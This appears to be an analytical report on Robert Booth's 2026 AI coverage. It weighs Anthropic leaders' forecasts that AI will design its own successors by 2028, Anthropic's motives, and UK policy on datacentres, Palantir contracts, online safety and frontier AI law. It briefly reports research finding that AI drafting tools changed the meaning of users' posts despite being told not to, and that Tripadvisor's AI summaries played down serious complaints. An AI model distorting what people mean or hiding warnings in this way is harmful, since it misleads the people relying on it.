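Landymore reports no data behind these dates, so readers have to rely mainly on Kaplan's judgement. His prediction about white-collar work will be fairly easy to check, but the one about a decision is much vaguer. It isn't clear who would decide on humanity's behalf or how anyone would know that they had, since a company could automate its research gradually without making one overall decision.

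Landymore also objects that some experts, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, don't believe the kind of model behind today's chatbots can become as powerful as Kaplan fears. If they are right, the decision may not arise by 2030.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. It also said its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, replied that this shows the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". The figures show that AI has taken over a large part of the work of building AI, but not that it can choose what to build. Anthropic itself said of recursive self-improvement that "we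 are not there yet".

### Jack Clark's forecasts

Clark made his own predictions in a lecture at Oxford University on 20 May 2026, which Booth covered. *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic* (2026), from the university's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes the lecture's theme as how to preserve mental autonomy and human sovereignty as AI becomes more powerful. More than 400 people attended, according to HAI Lab (2026), the Oxford research group that helped organise the lecture. There is a recording, and Clark published a lightly edited text.

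Clark (2026), in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, makes forecasts for the world and for his own life:

| Date | The world | Clark's own life |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | AI is good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" to science and potentially to the spread of bioweapons | AI systems run parts of his life autonomously |
| April 2027 | People and an AI system make a discovery that later wins a Nobel prize | He makes massive career changes, mostly through discussions with AI |
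| November 2027 | Autonomous companies earn tens of millions of dollars, and companies that combine people and AI earn hundreds of millions to billions | He reads more science fiction that AI has written for him than the ordinary kind |
| April 2028 | Two-legged robots begin useful work alongside tradespeople | He has learned an entirely new skill from an AI tutor |
| December 2028 | AI systems can design their own successors autonomously | AI helps him to a conceptual breakthrough that changes his life |

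By early December 2026, only the forecasts for November 2026 had come due. The biology forecast is hard to judge because Clark didn't say what would count as "highly relevant". Only he can say whether AI now runs parts of his life. The Nobel forecast will also be hard to settle on time, because the discovery is due by April 2027 but the prize could follow years later.

TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) summarised the Guardian's report of the lecture. Its dates match Clark's text, but it gives the revenue of autonomous companies as "millions" where Clark wrote "tens of millions".

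More importantly, the text of the lecture lists Clark's 2028 forecast without any odds. Sixteen days earlier, in *Automating AI Research*, he had put the chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He gave about 30% for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Someone who knew only the lecture could miss that he allowed up to a 40% chance that AI wouldn't be able to do this by the end of 2028.

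Clark's essay has far more evidence than Kaplan's reported remarks. On SWE-Bench, a test of real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. METR, a research organisation, estimates that in 2022 AI could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds. In 2026, it could do the same for tasks that would take about 12 hours. AI did less well at improving small, unfinished models. The best systems scored 25% to 28% on a test of this, compared with 51% for human researchers.

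The Oxford review helps in assessing Clark's forecast. High scores on engineering tasks are evidence that AI can do engineering, but the forecast also depends on research, and Clark admitted that it wasn't clear how much of that AI could automate. He argues that most progress in AI comes from routine engineering, so a system might improve itself without brilliant ideas. He also knows that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the trend across many of them. That works if the flaws differ and roughly cancel out, but less well if the tests share one, such as overrepresenting tasks whose answers a computer can check. The trend is strong evidence that AI will do more of the work, but weaker evidence that it will do all of it by a particular year.

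### Do the founders gain from their warnings?

Critics say Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI for its own benefit. In October 2025, responding to an essay by Clark, White House AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to suit itself. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) quotes him as saying its strategy was "based on fear-mongering". Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic rejects the charge.

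Other critics suspect the company wants publicity and investment. In June 2026 it called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public and not long after investors valued it at almost $1 trillion. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," Giansiracusa told Scientific American.

When Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described one of Anthropic's warnings as partly "a positioning play", Clark replied that the motive had always been to "tell the whole story", including the benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, blames a wider "crisis of trust" in companies and governments. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in August, he said that people would dismiss an advert promising that AI will cure cancer, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer".

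Neither reply shows that the warnings are free of self-interest, and probably nothing could. A better defence is that outsiders can check some of the evidence. In *Politico*, a link post on his blog, Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he tends to ignore such predictions from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but takes Clark more seriously because Clark has written a newsletter on AI research for years. That seems right, because a financial motive is a good reason to discount a claim that rests on the speaker's word, as Kaplan's dates mostly do. The motive matters less when an argument rests on public data that readers can check, though some of Clark's figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

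Insiders' knowledge doesn't necessarily make them good forecasters either. In a conversation after the lecture, published by the Cosmos Institute, Clark said that AI companies are repeatedly surprised by how fast their own systems improve. Anthropic had expected its models to become dangerously good at hacking, but it was still underprepared when Mythos arrived. If he is right, the companies have mostly underestimated their systems' progress, which is the opposite of what people who accuse them of hype would expect.

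Anthropic's actions are also evidence of how seriously it takes its warnings. In February 2026, two months after Booth's interview with Kaplan, the company dropped its central safety pledge. Until then, according to Fortune, it had promised not to train any model unless it could vouch for the safeguards beforehand. Critics can reasonably say that the company abandoned a promise that restricted it while continuing to warn the public. But this doesn't show that the danger is invented. In his lecture, Clark said that slowing down would probably be good if everyone did it, and that competition between companies and countries was drowning out concern about the risks. A company that believed this might drop its pledge even if it took the danger seriously.

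## Government AI policy, public contracts and social harms

Britain's Labour government wants to use AI to raise economic growth and make public services cheaper. Many of Booth's stories in 2026 were about people who objected to how the government was doing this, including Scottish councillors, the mayor of London and two parliamentary committees.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of winning the 2024 election, Labour asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write a plan for AI. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) made 50 recommendations. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the plan on 13 January 2025. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025), he promised 20 times as much public computing power, and faster planning permission and grid connections for datacentres. He also said Britain would "test and understand AI before we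 regulate it".

Starmer told his audience that the government would take forward all the recommendations. Its written reply, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), is a little more cautious. Ministers agreed to 47 recommendations and partially agreed to two. On the remaining one, about copyright, they said only that they had launched a consultation.

The economic promise was also less certain than it sounded. Horton (2025), in *UK government promises to revolutionise public services through AI*, reported that the gains could be worth up to £47bn a year, based on an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5% annually. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, uses a more recent OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year and converts the top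 of that range into £38bn of extra annual output. The same calculation gives about £12bn at the bottom. Both estimates describe what could happen if the whole economy adopts AI, so they don't measure what the plan itself will achieve.

Ministers accepted Clifford's advice to look for promising uses of AI in public services, try them out and expand the ones that work. Booth's story about the DWP's dropped prototypes appeared the same month, an early sign that expansion would be hard.

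### Growth zones and the Scottish pause

An AI growth zone is an area where the government gives datacentre developers better access to power and help with planning. Ministers chose Culham in Oxfordshire as the first zone. Its datacentre would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500.

Scotland matters a great deal to this policy because it has plenty of renewable energy, and it controls its own planning system. In July 2026 Booth reported that Scotland could freeze new datacentres, according to the directory *Robert Booth*. The Next Web's *Scotland could freeze new datacentres, threatening the UK’s AI plan* credits the Guardian with the news. According to the article, the national council of Scotland's governing party, the Scottish National Party, had voted to halt every project that didn't yet have planning permission.

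According to the SNP's motion, 24 "hyperscale" (very large) projects would together use more than one and a half times Scotland's peak electricity demand. Computer Weekly's *SNP council backs datacentre halt and creates Burnham dilemma* reports that the motion drew heavily on work by Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a countryside charity. The charity puts the projects' combined demand at 6,230MW, compared with a winter peak of just over 4,000MW.

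Three-quarters of the 6,230MW comes from a single developer, Apatura. Without its applications, the total would be about 1,560MW, well under half the peak. Many of the projects are also at a very early stage, and developers often publicise plans they never carry out. The charity's figure is therefore a poor forecast of demand but a better argument for a national strategy, because a council that considers one application at a time can't know how many of the others will go ahead. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, told Computer Weekly that Scotland needed strategic planning rather than "either a blanket moratorium or a free-for-all".

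On 16 September the Scottish government made environmental assessments compulsory for proposed datacentres above 50MW. Later that day, members of the Scottish Parliament backed a pause on decisions on hyperscale datacentres until ministers complete national guidance, according to Business Quarter's *Scotland pauses hyperscale data centre decisions* (2026). The pause is temporary and doesn't cover smaller projects, so it is much narrower than the freeze the SNP's council wanted.

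The Labour MP Scott Arthur writes in *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains* (2026) that the guidance is due by the end of 2026 and will define a "green data centre". The definition could matter more than the pause, because Scotland's planning framework already favours green data centres without defining them.

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in the summer, has refused to follow Scotland. "At this point, I won't go as far as a moratorium," he told the House of Commons on 9 September (Stan, 2026, *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed*). In November the growth minister called datacentres "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

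### Doubts about the growth zones

Other Guardian investigations questioned whether the zones were as substantial as ministers claimed. The law firm CMS summarises two without naming the reporters, so this evidence isn't enough to credit them to Booth. In one, the Guardian found that £20bn of a "potential" £30bn investment in North Tyneside was "totally hypothetical".

A separate FOI request supports that finding. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption asked the technology department about the £20bn that ministers had said the North East zone could attract. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the department described the figure as an estimate of the extra investment required to use the site's electricity supply. EuropeanPowell advised the campaign group on its research, but the explanation came from the department.

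A number produced this way depends on the size of the grid connection, not on whether anyone plans to spend the money. If each megawatt of an AI datacentre costs £20m to build and equip, for example, any site with a 1,000MW connection would "require" £20bn.

The Guardian also reported that the developers of the Lanarkshire zone had misrepresented its renewable energy infrastructure. In August 2026 ministers announced £300m of finance for the site. The UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* states that renewables will meet most of the site's energy needs "thanks to Scotland's low-carbon energy mix". This claim is about the Scottish grid, so it would be true even if the site had built no wind turbines or solar panels.

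Lanarkshire is more than an announcement, though. The developer, DataVita, says customers have contracted for every megawatt and the first building will be finished this year. The state is carrying much of the risk, because the publicly owned National Wealth Fund has guaranteed £202m of the £300m. The £300m is less than 4% of the £8bn of private investment that ministers expect the zone to bring.

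Jobs are the main benefit ministers promise people who live near datacentres. In his launch speech, Starmer promised 12,000 jobs from £14bn of datacentre investment, or one for every £1.2m. The Lanarkshire figures are 3,400 jobs from £8bn, or one for every £2.4m. Neither announcement separates permanent jobs from temporary construction work. Verdant, a think tank, estimated in September that planned datacentres would create about a quarter of the permanent jobs the industry projects. The government and techUK, the industry's trade body, reject its method.

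Local people have also had little say. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* finds that 84% of ministers' meetings about datacentres from July 2024 to June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. A high share is unsurprising, since ministers need to meet investors to attract them. But they met only two community groups, both after choosing those groups' areas as growth zones, which is harder to defend.

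### Palantir and the Metropolitan Police

Booth's Palantir stories are about the other half of Labour's policy, the use of AI in public services. The details below come from the directory's short summaries of his articles.

In May 2026 Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, blocked a £50m contract between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police. His office said the force had seriously breached procurement rules. Khan also cited Palantir's ethical record and the risk of *vendor lock-in*, in which a customer finds it too expensive to leave a supplier.

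Suppose a police force has used one company's software for three years. The company asks for £50m to renew, and a rival offers an equally good system for £40m. Moving the data and retraining staff would cost another £15m, so switching would cost £55m in total and the force renews. Because of this lock-in, the first company can charge up to £15m more than its rival without losing the customer. This is why critics object to what they describe as Palantir's practice of starting with small or free contracts. Even a free trial may make the later competition much less fair.

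Palantir accused Khan of politicising procurement and undermining public safety. The Metropolitan Police warned that losing the deal could make it harder to modernise and to maintain officer numbers during a budget shortfall. Labour was split, with some MPs backing Khan and others praising the technology.

Palantir's complaint is stronger against Khan's ethical objection than against his procurement objection. Whether a mayor should reject a supplier because of its work for foreign governments and militaries is a political question, and companies need to know in advance if such work will count against them. A breach of procurement rules would be a reason to stop the contract whoever the supplier was. Khan's remedy fits the procurement objection better, since City Hall agreed to work with the police on a new procurement plan and Palantir can still bid.

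The police argue that they need the software. If it does let fewer officers do the same work, a delay would tie up officers who could be doing something else. That is a reason to run a new competition quickly, but it doesn't show that Palantir would win. Experts told Booth that British alternatives were less developed because of a lack of investment, so a fair competition might still end with an American supplier.

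### The NHS and financial regulator contracts

Palantir also has a £330m contract to provide a data platform for the National Health Service (NHS). In July 2026 Booth reported that two parliamentary committees and more than 100 NHS data experts wanted the government to drop the contract. They cited weak privacy protections and distrust among patients and clinicians, and said there were alternatives. The government can use a break clause to end the contract in 2027, but defends it by saying the platform has improved hospitals' performance.

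These arguments are partly about different things. A platform can help hospitals run more operations and still put patients off sharing their data. The performance claim should be easier to settle, by comparing hospitals that adopted the platform with similar ones that hadn't yet. A simple before-and-after comparison would be less convincing, because waiting times change for many other reasons.

The third dispute is over Palantir's deal with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms. In June Booth reported critics' fears that the deal could expose sensitive data to the US government. The critics pointed to the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law that lets authorities order a company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The FCA replied that its data would stay encrypted and under its own control. Palantir also disputes the risk, citing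 legal and technical safeguards.

If only the FCA has the encryption keys, an American order to Palantir would produce data that US authorities could not read. But software generally has to decrypt data to analyse it, so the FCA's assurance depends on how well the arrangements keep Palantir's staff and systems away from the decrypted data. The critics have identified a legal route to the data, but the summary of Booth's story mentions no case in which US authorities have used it against a British regulator.

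A foreign government could also cut off a service. In a Commons debate in March 2026, the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley suggested defining sovereign technology as something "a foreign power could not switch off" (Hansard, 2026). In June the Commons science and technology committee called Britain's reliance on a few big technology suppliers an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026).

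That same month the White House restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that the committee concluded in July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology. Booth covered the end of the restrictions, which the US lifted after deciding that Anthropic's improved safeguards were good enough. The episode makes a cut-off much easier to imagine. But the US imposed the restrictions because it feared the models could help with cyber-attacks, so they are weaker evidence that it would disable hospital software in an allied country.

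The government has a £500m Sovereign AI Fund to reduce this dependence, but Booth reported in his July story about Scotland that American owners ultimately control nearly half of the firms the fund supports.

### Copyright and AI training

None of the 23 stories in the directory is about copyright. British law lets researchers copy works for computer analysis if the research is non-commercial. Clifford recommended rules "at least as competitive" as the European Union's, which also allow commercial copying unless the copyright owner objects. In December 2024 the government proposed a similar opt-out system.

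AI companies argue that without such an exception they will train their models in other countries. Musicians, writers and publishers reply that an opt-out makes them responsible for stopping a use they never agreed to, and that they can't easily object if they don't know who has copied their work. Parliament left the rule unchanged in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which instead required ministers to report on the options.

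### Children, intimate images and work

Booth has written more about children and social media than about copyright or chatbots. In July 2026 he reported that Ofcom, the communications regulator, was investigating TikTok because it doubted that the app could reliably identify children. The government was then preparing to ban under-16s from social media. Such a ban depends on age checks, so Ofcom's doubts apply to the policy as well as to TikTok.

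Ministers planned a midnight-to-6am curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds that would be on by default but that teenagers could switch off. Government-commissioned research had found that young people slept better with curfews and coped with them better than with other restrictions, though some felt cut off from friends. These findings don't show how many teenagers would leave an optional curfew on. Bereaved parents disagree about the ban itself, and children's organisations say that age limits aren't enough without changes to the services.

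The TikTok story also mentions Meta's announcement that it would alert parents when children discussed self-harm with its AI chatbots. The alerts could bring help sooner, but they could also discourage children who don't want their parents to know from talking about self-harm at all.

In May Booth reported that Ofcom would strengthen its codes of practice to require platforms to detect and block intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made "deepfakes". Platforms commonly do this by comparing each upload with digital fingerprints of known images. This works well against reposted images, but a newly generated deepfake has no fingerprint on file. Campaigners welcomed the change but said binding requirements were still necessary.

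Booth's recent stories about work are mostly about what employees are willing to build, rather than jobs lost to AI. Google DeepMind's London staff voted to seek a union because they worried about how the American and Israeli governments used the company's AI. In May the company declined to recognise a union voluntarily but agreed to formal talks through Acas, the state conciliation service.

### AI tools that change what people mean

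Another July story covered research from Oxford and Potsdam on AI tools that help people draft messages. The researchers found that the tools changed the meaning of posts on subjects such as abortion, religion and climate change, even when told to preserve it. Tools from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral tended to make posts more liberal, while Grok tended to move them to the right.

The researchers warned that small changes could add up across platforms and reshape public opinion. The size of the effect depends on how widely people use the tools and how far the tools move each post. If a tool moves posts by two points on a scale from 0 to 100, and people use it for 30% of posts, the average shift across all posts is 0.6 points. Tools that lean in opposite directions would partly cancel out in that average, but they could still push two groups of users further apart. Altered posts don't necessarily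 alter opinions, because readers don't simply adopt the views they see.

Booth reported a similar problem with Tripadvisor's AI summaries of hotel reviews. Which?, a consumer group, found that the summaries played down serious complaints. One called a hotel spotless although the hotel faced a mass lawsuit over food poisoning. Tripadvisor said it was refining the tool and that the summaries were meant to complement full reviews. A person who drafts a post with AI can read it before publishing, but someone who reads only a summary gets no warning that complaints have been played down.

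### Legislation on advanced AI in December 2026

In January 2025 ministers promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful AI models and said they intended to put AISI on a statutory footing. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. AISI tests models with companies' consent, but nothing obliges them to give it access before release, report incidents or act on its findings. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a model's release, and recommended laws to close them.

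Ministers have sent mixed signals on AI regulation. In October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate common safeguards before introducing a British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

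A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he argued most of the development happens in the United States and China, and that a British law could restrict access to the results. He told the BBC that no single country could pass such a law, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

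His position is compatible with the October proposal, because allowing ministers to test a model when they choose is weaker than requiring every advanced model to pass a test. His worry about access is also reasonable, since a company could launch a model elsewhere first if British tests were slow. But companies that already let AISI test their models would lose little if testing became compulsory. They have more reason to fear the power to halt a release, and Parliament could require tests without granting that power.
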